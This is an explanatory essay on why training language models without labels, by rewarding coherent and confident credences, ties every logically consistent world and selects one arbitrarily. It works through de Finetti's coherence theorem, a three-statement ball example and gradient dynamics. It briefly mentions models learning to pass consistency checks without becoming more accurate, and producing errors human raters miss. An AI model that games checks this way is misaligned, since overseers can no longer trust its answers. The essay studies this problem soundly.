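# Why rewarding confidence in coherent beliefs selects an arbitrary consistent world

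## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Developers usually train a language model for a task with labels, which are answers that a person, an answer key or a computer program has marked as correct. For some questions nobody can supply labels, so researchers have tried rewarding a model when its answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives a statement a probability of 70% should give its negation 30%, and a computer can check this without knowing whether the statement is true. A model can pass such checks by being uncertain about everything, so many of these methods also reward confidence. But false answers can be as consistent as true ones, and a model can give them with complete confidence. A training signal made only of consistency and confidence gives the same top score to every consistent set of confident answers, so something else must determine which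 set the model ends up with.

### Why train without labels

One reason to do without human labels is that they can teach a model the wrong thing. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this happens. A model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce human errors, such as common misconceptions. A model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters don't notice, because the training rewards answers that look true. Burns and colleagues attribute both problems to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability in the model, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them.

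The difficulty grows once a model is better at a task than the people who would check it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates this with chess. People can measure how well a chess program plays overall because anyone can see who won a game, but no human player is strong enough to settle whether a particular move by a superhuman program was right. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues found few settings outside games where models were that strong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) treats the shortage of labels as a general limit on training. Labels take a lot of human work, and reliable ones become harder to get as models match or pass the specialists in a field. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related worry about using AI systems for AI safety research, where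 the proposed solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate.

Answers can also be missing for reasons unrelated to superhuman ability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) studies predictions of future events, some of which nobody can check before 2028. As Fluri and colleagues point out, a court that keeps a suspect in jail never learns whether the suspect would have offended if released, and people may disagree about the right decision anyway.

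People can still provide some useful supervision. According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, even the best experts know only one narrow area, but a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to rule out heart disease. Developers can also train a model on easy questions that people can answer and hope that the improvement extends to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call this easy-to-hard generalisation. They also discuss a more radical option, unsupervised elicitation, which uses no correct answers.

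*Label-free supervision* is a broader name for that option. It means training a model, or drawing answers out of it, on questions for which nobody supplies the correct answers. "Label-free" describes only those questions. People still wrote much of the text the model learned from earlier, and people choose the questions and the rules the answers must obey.

### Checking answers against each other

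Answers can contradict one another even when nobody can verify them individually. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, before the 2026 football World Cup, gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. To be consistent, the forecaster also had to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive it to win the tournament. A lower figure would have shown that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but not which one.

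A *consistency check* is a test of this kind. It compares several answers by a rule of logic or probability that the right answers must obey, so whoever runs it does not need to know the right answers. Fluri and colleagues formalize this with two relations, P and Q. Whenever the questions satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. A model fails the check if its answers to questions that satisfy P do not satisfy Q. In the football case, P holds because winning the cup entails surviving the group stage, and Q requires the probability of winning the cup to be no greater than the probability of surviving the group stage.

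Another simple check is that two rewordings of the same question should receive the same probability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the rules that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be correct and that two responses cannot each be better than the other.

A failed check proves that something is wrong, but a pass proves much less. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple checks. A model trained on the checks may also learn to score well on them without becoming more accurate, a risk Paleka and colleagues raise when they discuss using their own checks as a training target.

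### Worlds and credences

A *credence* is the probability that a person or a model gives to a statement, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a person who is 70% sure of having switched off the gas. Researchers can estimate a language model's credence by asking it to state a number, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text.

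A *world* is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration. There are 2^L ways to assign true or false to L statements, but usually fewer worlds, because some assignments are inconsistent (Nilsson, 1986, *Probabilistic Logic*). For example, if a statement is false in a world, its conjunction with any other statement must also be false in that world. Exactly one world matches the facts, and a person who is uncertain does not know which.

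A world in this sense specifies only which statements on the list are true and which are false. Two situations that differ only in other matters therefore count as the same world.

Credences are *coherent* when some way of spreading probability over the worlds would produce them, with the credence in each statement equal to the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Coherent credences are therefore weighted averages of worlds. *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* (Bradley, 2017) describes this result, associated with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, as well known.

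### Three statements about a ball

The smallest example that shows the whole problem has three statements. A and B are any two statements that can be true or false independently of each other, and C is the statement "A and B". In a concrete version from Filipp and Svozil's *Boole-Bell-type inequalities in Mathematica*, somebody draws a ball from an urn, A is "the ball is yellow", B is "the ball is wooden", and C is "the ball is yellow and wooden". If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, there are eight combinations of values for (A, B, C). Four are impossible, such as (1, 1, 0), where the ball is yellow and the ball is wooden, but "the ball is yellow and wooden" is false. The four possible combinations are called worlds.

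| World (A, B, C) | A: yellow | B: wooden | C: yellow and wooden | A ball that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | false | false | false | red plastic |
| (1, 0, 0) | true | false | false | yellow plastic |
| (0, 1, 0) | false | true | false | red wood |
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true | yellow wood |

Let a, b and c be a model's credences in the three statements. The credence c cannot be greater than a or b, because a ball that is both yellow and wooden must be yellow and must be wooden. It also cannot be negative. Finally, c cannot be less than a + b − 1, because the chance that the ball has at least one of the two properties is a + b − c, and that chance cannot exceed 1. Credences of (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) satisfy the other rules but break this one, since they would make the chance of a yellow or wooden ball 1.1. Filipp and Svozil note that these inequalities are sufficient as well as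 necessary, so any three numbers that satisfy them are the probabilities of some possible urn.

A model that answers (1/2, 1/2, 1/4) passes, because its credence in C is below the other two and above a + b − 1, which is 0. These credences come from giving each of the four worlds a probability of 1/4. If the list also included "A or B", "A but not B" and similar statements, the model would still pass, provided it worked out those credences in the same way. Its answers reflect an understanding of the word "and" but no knowledge of the ball.

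This is *hedging*, which means giving noncommittal credences that pass the checks but carry little information. Paleka and colleagues mention a cruder form, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. That forecaster passes the checks on negations and rewordings, but they expect that a wide enough variety of checks would be hard to pass without a consistent picture of the world. Extra checks do catch the 50% forecaster. "A and B" and "A but not B" exclude each other and together make up A, so if each has a credence of 1/2, A must have a credence of 1, not 1/2. But no number of checks will catch a model that spreads its probability evenly over the worlds, because its credences are coherent by construction.

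### Adding a reward for confidence

The usual remedy is to reward confidence as well. Burns and colleagues did this for the simplest case, a statement and its negation. A penalty for inconsistency is zero when both have a probability of one half, so they added a second penalty that is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is 0. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on the sum of the two penalties. The second penalty is not enough alone, because a probe could avoid it by giving 0 to both a statement and its negation, just as the impossible (1, 1, 0) for the ball would meet a requirement only that credences be extreme.

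In the ball example, we can measure lack of confidence by adding up the distance of each of the three credences from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The hedge scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.25. Penalizing the model by this amount pushes its credences toward 0 and 1. Any method of moving credences in this direction is called *sharpening*, and a penalty in the training objective is one of several. He and colleagues describe methods that reward a language model for concentrating its probability on few continuations, and others that ask the model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. Neither kind of method requires knowing the right answer.

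All four worlds pass every check, and each has a penalty of 0. If the ball is in fact yellow plastic, the model gets a penalty of 0 for the correct answer, (1, 0, 0), but also for (0, 1, 0), in which the ball is wooden and not yellow. The confidence reward rules out the hedged answer but does not favor any of the four worlds over the others.

The change can make a model's answers less accurate. A common measure of error squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 or 0) and adds the results. If the ball is yellow and plastic, the hedge has an error of 9/16, and the three false worlds have errors of 1, 2 and 2. Moving from the hedge to any of these false worlds increases both the model's reward and its error. The hedge may also have been the reasonable answer for somebody who has not seen the ball. Canavan and colleagues make a similar point about questions with no factual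 answer, such as disputed political values, for which they want a method to return middling scores.

### What the reward leaves open

Even when several worlds tie, training produces one model, whose answers lie at or near one of those worlds, so something must break the tie. Calling the choice *arbitrary* means that something other than evidence of truth made it. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) list the prompt's wording, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model among the factors that may decide it. They find no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge over some other feature of the text.

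An arbitrary choice can be deterministic. Suppose a procedure rounds each credence to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. It will always turn (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) into (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) into (0, 1, 0). Getting the same result on repeated runs shows that the procedure is stable, but it could still be wrong.

The starting credences may of course contain evidence. A model that has read a great deal about a subject may lean toward the truth before any label-free training begins, and sharpening will then carry it the rest of the way. In that case the reward has made good use of evidence that was already there. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, ask where the "supervision" in such methods comes from, and answer that it is already present in the pretrained model, meaning the model as it stands after learning to predict large amounts of text. (They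 use "coherence" for something richer than obedience to the rules of probability: how well the model can predict a whole set of answers taken together.)

For any method of this kind, we need to know which worlds its reward leaves tied and what further assumption picks out the true one. The true world is *identifiable* when the training signal, with that assumption built in, gives it a strictly better score than every other world. One possible assumption is that a pretrained model's predictions favour true answers over false ones. Another is that its initial judgements are right more often than chance, so that sharpening moves more of them toward the truth than away from it. Researchers who work with activations may instead assume that truth corresponds to a direction in activation space that a probe can find. Alternatively, somebody can look at the ball. Learning that it is wooden rules out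 two of the four worlds, and then learning that it is not yellow rules out one more.

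## Why coherent probabilities are mixtures of possible worlds

Bruno de Finetti derived the set of coherent credences, the weighted averages of worlds, by asking which betting prices protect a person from a guaranteed loss. He made this argument in a 1937 essay, reprinted in English as *Foresight* (1992). He later reached the same set with an argument based on accuracy instead of money. This second argument is more relevant to training because it shows how much a model gains from becoming coherent and what it must still learn from another source.

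### Credences as prices

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. A person with a credence of 0.7 in the statement regards $0.70 as a fair price for the ticket. In de Finetti's betting scheme, the person must accept trades of any size at that price, whether buying or selling (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2023, *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*). When there are several statements, an opponent sees all the prices and then chooses how many tickets of each kind the person buys or sells. These numbers are the *stakes*, which are negative for tickets the person sells. The prices permit a *sure loss* if some choice of stakes costs the person money in every world. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

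In the ball example, the credences (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) for "yellow", "wooden" and "yellow and wooden" broke one of the inequalities. An opponent can turn that into a sure loss by selling the person tickets on "yellow" and "wooden" and buying a ticket on "yellow and wooden" from them. The person pays $1.30 and receives $0.20, a net cost of $1.10. If the ball is yellow and wooden, the person collects $2 and pays out $1. If it has just one of the properties, they collect $1, and if it has neither, they collect nothing. Together, the trades amount to a ticket on "yellow or wooden", which pays at most $1, so the person loses at least $0.10 whatever the ball is like.

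Prices that guarantee a profit on some set of trades are just as bad, because the opponent can reverse every trade. Gilio and Sanfilippo give an example with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.8 in "A or B". Someone who buys the first two tickets and sells the third at these prices gains at least $0.10 in every world, so whoever takes the other side loses at least that much.

### The theorem and its proof

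A person's credences in n statements form a point p = (p₁, …, pₙ) in n-dimensional space. Each world v is also a point, with every coordinate equal to 0 or 1. The coherent set is the *convex hull* of the worlds, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. De Finetti's theorem is that credences avoid a sure loss exactly when they lie in this set.

If the stakes are s = (s₁, …, sₙ), the person's gain in world v is

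s · (v − p) = s₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(vₙ − pₙ).

Suppose first that p is a weighted average of worlds. With the same weights, the gains in those worlds average to s · (p − p), which is zero. Numbers with a weighted average of zero cannot all be negative, so no choice of stakes produces a loss in every world.

Now suppose that p lies outside the hull. Some point q in the hull is nearest to p. Let the stakes be s = p − q. For every world v,

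(p − q) · (v − q) ≤ 0.

If this product were positive for some world, the directions from q to p and from q to v would form an acute angle. A short step from q toward v would then stay inside the hull and come closer to p, which is impossible because q is already the nearest point. It follows that

s · (v − p) = (p − q) · (v − q) − |p − q|² ≤ −|p − q|²,

where |p − q| is the distance between the two points. The person therefore loses at least |p − q|² in every world, and the opponent can make the loss as large as he likes by multiplying the stakes.

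Draw a flat surface through q at right angles to the line from q to p, and no world lies on the same side as p. This surface is a separating hyperplane, and its coefficients are the stakes of the sure-loss bet. For the credences p = (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), the nearest coherent point is q = (2/3, 17/30, 7/30), or about (0.667, 0.567, 0.233). Subtracting q from p gives (1/30, 1/30, −1/30). Multiplying by 30 gives the stakes (1, 1, −1), which mean buying A and B and selling C.

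### The coherent set for the ball

The three credences a, b and c are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The four worlds are four of the cube's eight corners, and their convex hull is a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. It consists of the points that satisfy the inequalities from the previous section:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

We can check this by working out the weights. The world with a yellow wooden ball must have weight c, because it is the only one in which C is true. Yellow plastic then has weight a − c, red wood has b − c, and red plastic has the remaining 1 − a − b + c. The credences are a mixture of worlds exactly when none of these four weights is negative, and those four conditions are the inequalities above. On each face of the tetrahedron, one of the weights is zero, so one kind of ball has no chance of being drawn.

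The tetrahedron fills one sixth of the cube, so three credences picked independently and uniformly at random would be coherent one time in six. The hedge, (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), is at the tetrahedron's center.

Each corner, or *vertex*, of a coherent set is one world. A mixture gives a statement a credence of 1 only if the statement is true in every world with positive weight, and a credence of 0 only if it is false in all of them. If every credence is 0 or 1, then only one world can have positive weight. The cube's other four corners lie outside the tetrahedron.

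### How hard coherence is to check

Checking two or three related statements does not always reveal incoherence. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, imagines a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of the patients, which implies an average of 1.8 genes per patient, but the doctor's belief requires an average of at least 2. The figures for any two of the genes are compatible with the belief, and the conflict appears only when the third is added. Finger also shows how the doctor can be made to lose money for certain, using tickets that pay $1 if a statement about a patient is true. The doctor sells a ticket on each gene for $0.60 and, for each pair of genes, buys a ticket for $1 on the patient having at least one of them. The doctor then loses at least $0.20 under all eight possible combinations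 of genes.

A general test of coherence is to look for suitable weights on the worlds. Nilsson's method writes this as a system of linear equations with one unknown for each world. But fifty logically independent statements have 2⁵⁰ worlds, so their system would have more than a thousand trillion unknowns.

Any coherent credences in n statements can be written as a mixture of at most n + 1 of those worlds, by Carathéodory's theorem in geometry. The weights have to satisfy n + 1 equations, one for each credence and one that makes them add up to 1. If more than n + 1 worlds have positive weight, we can shift weight among them, keeping every equation satisfied, until one weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most n + 1 worlds. The ball example has three statements, and a point inside the tetrahedron needs all four worlds.

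Anyone can therefore prove that a set of credences is coherent by giving a short list of worlds and weights, which can be checked quickly. Finding the list may be much harder. If every credence is 1, the credences are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is *NP-complete*. This means that its solutions are easy to check, and that a fast method for solving every case of it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The coherence problem, or *probabilistic satisfiability*, is also NP-complete. Finger credits the proof to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou in 1988, and notes that the problem remains this hard for some kinds of statement whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide.

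This limit applies to the worst case, and programs can often avoid listing all the worlds. Finger describes column generation, a method that starts with a small set of candidate truth assignments and tries to build the credences from them. If it fails, the failed attempt supplies a trial separating plane. A logic solver then searches for a world on the same side of the plane as the credences. If it finds one, the program adds that world to the set and tries again. If there is none, the plane separates the credences from every world, so they are incoherent.

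### A second criterion: accuracy

The betting argument assumes a miser who cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Even if it succeeds, it gives a practical reason for being coherent, whereas Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, wanted a reason based on how well beliefs fit the facts. Some defenders reply that the bets only illustrate a deeper fault, which is putting two different values on the same thing. The ball example fits that reading, since the person pays $1.10 for a ticket worth at most $1. Joyce accepts this as the best interpretation of the argument but objects that the inconsistency is still in the person's preferences, not their beliefs.

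De Finetti's second criterion can answer the objection. It scores credences by squared error, the measure used in the previous section. One set of credences *dominates* another if it has a smaller error in every world. Credences are coherent exactly when no other credences dominate them.

Joyce illustrates this with a person who has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation. Joyce charges the person the average of the two squared errors in dollars, which is $0.10 if the statement is true and $0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost $0.09 and $0.49, a penny less either way.

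The proof uses the same nearest point q as before. For any world v,

|v − p|² = |v − q|² + |p − q|² − 2(p − q) · (v − q).

The product at the end is never positive, so subtracting twice its value cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The error of p therefore exceeds the error of q by at least |p − q|² in every world. Moving from p to q is called projecting p onto the coherent set. The table shows the results for (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) and for the sure-loss bet.

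| World (A, B, C) | Result of the bet | Error before projection | Error after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) red plastic | −$1.10 | 0.890 | 0.820 |
| (1, 0, 0) yellow plastic | −$0.10 | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| (0, 1, 0) red wood | −$0.10 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| (1, 1, 1) yellow wood | −$0.10 | 0.890 | 0.887 |

The guaranteed improvement is small here, 1/300, because the original credences were close to coherent.

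Much of the later work is about whether the result depends on squaring the errors. Joyce's 1998 paper extended it to any measure of inaccuracy that met a list of conditions. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce later conceded that some of those conditions lacked a good justification, and that he had not adequately defended the claim that coherent credences always escape domination. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved both halves of the result for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect a lower penalty from reporting their actual credences than from reporting anything else. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The proof has the same structure as the one above, with another measure of separation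 in place of squared distance. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, examines which conditions the result needs.

Some restriction on the penalty is necessary. The plain distance between each credence and the truth, for example, is not a proper penalty. Predd and colleagues calculate that a person whose real credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65. This penalty can even favor incoherence. Suppose a ball must be exactly one of red, yellow and blue. Credences of 1/3 in each color are coherent, and their total distance from the truth is 4/3 whatever the color is. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent, because the ball must be one of the colors, yet their total distance is only 1.

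The betting and accuracy criteria agree in the setting used here, a finite list of statements that are each true or false. They can disagree in other settings. In *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, Steeger (2018) constructs estimates of chances in quantum theory that no other estimates dominate in accuracy but that still permit a sure loss.

### What repairing incoherence leaves open

Projection lowers the error whichever world is true, so the improvement is not evidence for any particular world. The calculation uses only the credences and the list of worlds. It turns (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) into (0.667, 0.567, 0.233) whether the ball is yellow and wooden or red and plastic.

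Projection reduces the error most, by 0.07, in the world where the ball is red plastic. But the repaired credences lie on the face of the tetrahedron where that world has a weight of zero, so they imply that such a ball is impossible. Someone who bought A and B and sold C at the repaired prices would pay $1, break even in three of the worlds and lose all of it if the ball was red plastic. Coherence permits this because the loss is not certain. Flaminio (2021), in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, discusses a more demanding condition, *strict coherence*, under which any bet that could lose money must also be able to win some. For true-or-false statements, it requires a probability distribution that gives every world a positive weight. Fully confident credences put all the weight on a single world, so they always fail this condition when there is more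 than one.

Accuracy dominance also does not always settle how to repair incoherent credences. In Joyce's example of a statement and its negation, the nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.7 and 0.3. But any credence in the statement between about 0.684 and 0.707, with the remainder assigned to its negation, also reduces the error whether the statement is true or false.

Once credences are coherent, no change can make them more accurate in every world. Let p be coherent and g be any other credences. If we average the squared errors over the worlds, using weights that produce p, the average for g exceeds the average for p by |p − g|², so g is less accurate than p in at least one world. Moving from one coherent point to another therefore improves accuracy in some worlds and reduces it in others. Whether the move is a good one depends on evidence about which world is true.

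De Finetti did not expect coherence to do more than this. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he wrote that his theory does not treat opinions about probability as "uniquely determined and justifiable". He also rejected the idea that someone with no information should give every possibility equal probability. In his view, an even distribution is as specific an opinion as any other, just as not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. He added that "zero degrees" means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The hedge for the ball is similarly arbitrary. Spreading probability evenly over the four worlds gives "yellow" a credence of 1/2. If we drop "wooden" from the list and keep "yellow" and "yellow and wooden", only three worlds remain, and an even spread gives "yellow" a credence of 2/3.

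De Finetti noted that when people start with different coherent opinions, their conclusions draw closer as their experience grows, provided their initial opinions meet mild restrictions.

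## Why rewarding confidence does not favour the true world

The people in de Finetti's account come to agree because they gain experience. A model that trains only on coherence and confidence gains none.

### Every world gets the same score

In the ball example, the confidence penalty was each credence's distance from 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. Another choice, for a credence p, is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. A third is the binary entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. All three are zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

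Let h be any penalty with that property, and suppose training minimizes

L(p) = D(p) + h(p₁) + … + h(pₙ),

where D(p) is a penalty for incoherence that is zero for coherent credences and positive for all others. No term can be negative, so L is zero only if every term is zero. D(p) is zero only if p lies in the coherent set, and the other terms are all zero only if every credence is 0 or 1. The points that meet both conditions are the vertices of the coherent set, which are the worlds. L therefore reaches its minimum at every world and nowhere else. Giving the terms different positive weights does not change this, and neither does adding up the loss over many lists of statements.

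There is also nowhere stable to stop between the worlds. Suppose the credences are coherent but do not form a world. They then mix at least two worlds, so they can move a little toward either one, at the other's expense, and stay coherent. Let d be the direction of such a move and t its size, with negative t for the opposite direction. The sum of the p(1 − p) terms becomes

(its present value) + t × (its slope along d) − t²|d|².

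Moving in at least one direction immediately lowers the penalty, and moving in either direction does so when the slope is zero. Training can stop between worlds only when the forces on it balance exactly, and a small disturbance will upset that balance.

A designer could break the tie, for example by adding a small penalty to the loss for every statement the model calls true. In the ball example, (0, 0, 0), the red plastic ball, would then have the lowest loss. But it would have the lowest loss whichever ball somebody had drawn, because the loss depends only on the credences and the rules of logic. A fixed preference among the four worlds is right for only one of the four kinds of ball.

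The same tie occurs in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used penalty for outputs that break a rule. They designed the penalty to be zero for every assignment that satisfies the rule, and they prove that it is. When the rule is that an image belongs to exactly one class, the penalty measures how close the outputs are to choosing one class, "regardless of which output is correct".

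*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a rule is the only supervision. A network sees three images of handwritten digits and must read them so that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule perfectly by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### The starting point decides

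Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. The slope of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, so a step of size η adds η(2p − 1) to each credence. Credences above 1/2 rise and those below 1/2 fall, and they move faster the farther they are from 1/2. To keep the credences coherent, we can project them onto the coherent set after each step.

If a model starts with credences of (0.55, 0.45, 0.2) in "yellow", "wooden" and "yellow and wooden", the third credence falls to 0 while the first rises to about 0.58 and the second falls to about 0.42. The credences are then on the edge of the tetrahedron that joins the yellow plastic ball to the red wooden one, and they continue along it to (1, 0, 0), yellow plastic. If the model starts from (0.45, 0.55, 0.2) instead, the same procedure ends at (0, 1, 0), red wood. Changing two initial credences by 0.1 each therefore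 reverses the model's final answer on both color and material.

The procedure can also overturn one of the model's initial beliefs. Suppose the credences are (0.62, 0.58, 0.3), so the ball is probably yellow and probably wooden. Rounding each credence separately would give (1, 1, 0), which is impossible. Under gradient descent, the first two credences rise and the third falls until they reach (0.65, 0.60, 0.25), where c = a + b − 1 and c cannot fall further unless a + b falls too. As c continues to fall, it forces the other two down as well, until the credences reach (0.6, 0.4, 0). They then move to (1, 0, 0). The model started with a credence of 0.58 that the ball was wooden and ended certain that it was not. If "yellow and wooden" had not been on the list, both of the first two credences would have risen to 1.

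The hedge, (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), shows the influence of the list more clearly. The penalty does not move the first two credences, because they are exactly 1/2. It pushes the third down, and the credences settle at (1/2, 1/2, 0), one of the unstable balances described above. A small change then sends them to yellow plastic, red wood or red plastic, depending on its direction, but not to yellow wood, which was ruled out when the third credence fell to 0.

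If "yellow or wooden" replaces "yellow and wooden" on the list, an even spread over the four worlds gives it a credence of 3/4. The penalty pushes that up to 1, which rules out the red plastic ball instead. If both compound statements are on the list, the penalty rules out both the yellow wooden ball and the red plastic one. The even spread does not change if the list contains "yellow", "wooden" and all four combinations, such as "yellow but not wooden", because that list treats the worlds alike. The choice of statements therefore affects which worlds the model can reach, even if whoever wrote the list had no view about the ball.

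Training a real network changes its credences only indirectly, through its parameters. One parameter may affect many answers, so the credences will follow different paths than if training adjusted them directly, and may end at different worlds. The tie remains because it depends only on the loss, not on how the loss is minimized.

### What sharpening costs and when it helps

Credences are *calibrated* if statements that receive a credence of r are true a fraction r of the time. Suppose a model has calibrated credences of r in a group of statements but reports q for each of them. Its expected squared error per statement is

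r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

Reporting r gives an error of r(1 − r). If r is at least 1/2 and the model rounds it up to 1, the error rises by (1 − r)² to 1 − r.

| Calibrated credence | Error if reported as it is | Error if rounded to 1 | Share of answers correct, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |

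Rounding increases the error most when the model is least certain. It doubles the error at a credence of 0.5 and barely changes it at 0.99. The logarithmic rule penalises rounding far more, because a credence of 1 in a false statement receives an infinite penalty.

The last column shows why this damage is easy to miss. A test that counts correct answers gives credences of 0.7 and 1 the same score, because both count as answering "true". Rounding a single credence to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore does not lower accuracy.

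Sharpening can also reduce squared error if the model is underconfident. Suppose it gives credence p to statements that are true a fraction r of the time. Rounding p up to 1 helps when r is closer to 1 than to p, that is, when r is greater than (1 + p)/2. If the model gives 0.6 to statements that are true 90% of the time, its mean squared error is 0.18, and rounding reduces it to 0.10. Reporting 0.9 would reduce it to 0.09. But a developer needs some known answers to find out that the model is underconfident.

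Known answers also explain the success of confidence penalties in semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only 100 labelled images. It classified 78.5% of the test images correctly. They then added unlabelled images to the training, with a penalty that pushed the network to confidently assign exactly one digit to each. Accuracy rose to 98.4% with this penalty and to 96.3% with a plain entropy penalty. They argue that a network must find a better boundary between the classes to classify the unlabelled images confidently too. The 100 labels determine which group of images is called "3" and which is called "8".

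Even with labels, rewarding confidence did not always help. Xu and colleagues also tried self-training, which periodically uses the network's own predictions as labels when their confidence is above 95%. Accuracy fell to 72.6%, lower than without the unlabelled images.

### Collapse without a reward for confidence

A model can still settle on one world after the confidence penalty is removed. Suppose a network gives a probability to every assignment of true and false, including the impossible ones. It computes a number z for each assignment, called a *logit*, and converts the logits to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to e^z. Let S be the total probability of the worlds. The loss −log S penalizes only the probability on impossible assignments, so every distribution over the worlds has a loss of zero, including an even one.

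Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, prove that gradient descent on this loss nevertheless favours whichever world starts with the highest probability. They study training examples that come with several acceptable answers, and here the acceptable answers are the worlds. A step of size λ raises the logit of a world with probability pⱼ by

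λ pⱼ (1 − S)/S,

and lowers the logit of an impossible assignment by λ times its probability. The boost to each world is proportional to the probability it already has. After the step, the ratio between the probabilities of worlds m and n is

(pₘ/pₙ) × exp[λ(pₘ − pₙ)(1 − S)/S].

If world m was ahead, the exponent is positive and its lead grows. Suppose the two worlds have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, S is 0.5 and λ is 1. The ratio grows from 2 to about 2.21 in one step. In the limit, the leading world ends up with all the probability, which Zombori and colleagues call *winner-take-all*. If several worlds start tied for first place, they share the probability equally, but random starting parameters make an exact tie very unlikely.

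The theorem covers a single training example and a network with one linear layer followed by a softmax. It describes a limit that training may approach slowly, because as the impossible assignments lose probability, S approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, and the leader gains less with each step. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on a small example with three worlds. The resulting distributions were spread out but skewed toward the corners, where one world has all the probability.

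Larger networks can behave similarly. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) trained a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, to assign probabilities to four combinations of two lights. Three of the combinations were allowed, and the training labels said only whether a combination was allowed. The network came to favour the same one of its three allowed outputs for every allowed image, whatever the image showed.

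Early commitment can also make a model miss evidence that would have settled the question. Zombori and colleagues gave a network one input with two sets of acceptable answers, {A, B} and {A, C}, with only A in both. They trained the network briefly toward B and C, then on the two sets for 200 steps. With three possible outputs, the network always found A. With ten, it missed A in 6 of 30 trials, and with a hundred, it missed A in all ten trials.

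### Outputs that cannot express a tie

Many neurosymbolic systems produce one probability per statement instead of one per combination of statements. They then multiply the statements' probabilities together, as if the statements were independent given the input. Van Krieken and colleagues show that this can force a model to be certain.

One example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on. Three worlds remain: only red is on, only green is on, or neither is. If the network treats the lamps as independent and gives them probabilities r and g of being on, the probability that both are on is rg. The loss is −log(1 − rg), which is zero only if r or g is zero. To minimise the loss, the network must be certain that a particular lamp is off, even if nothing in the image shows which one.

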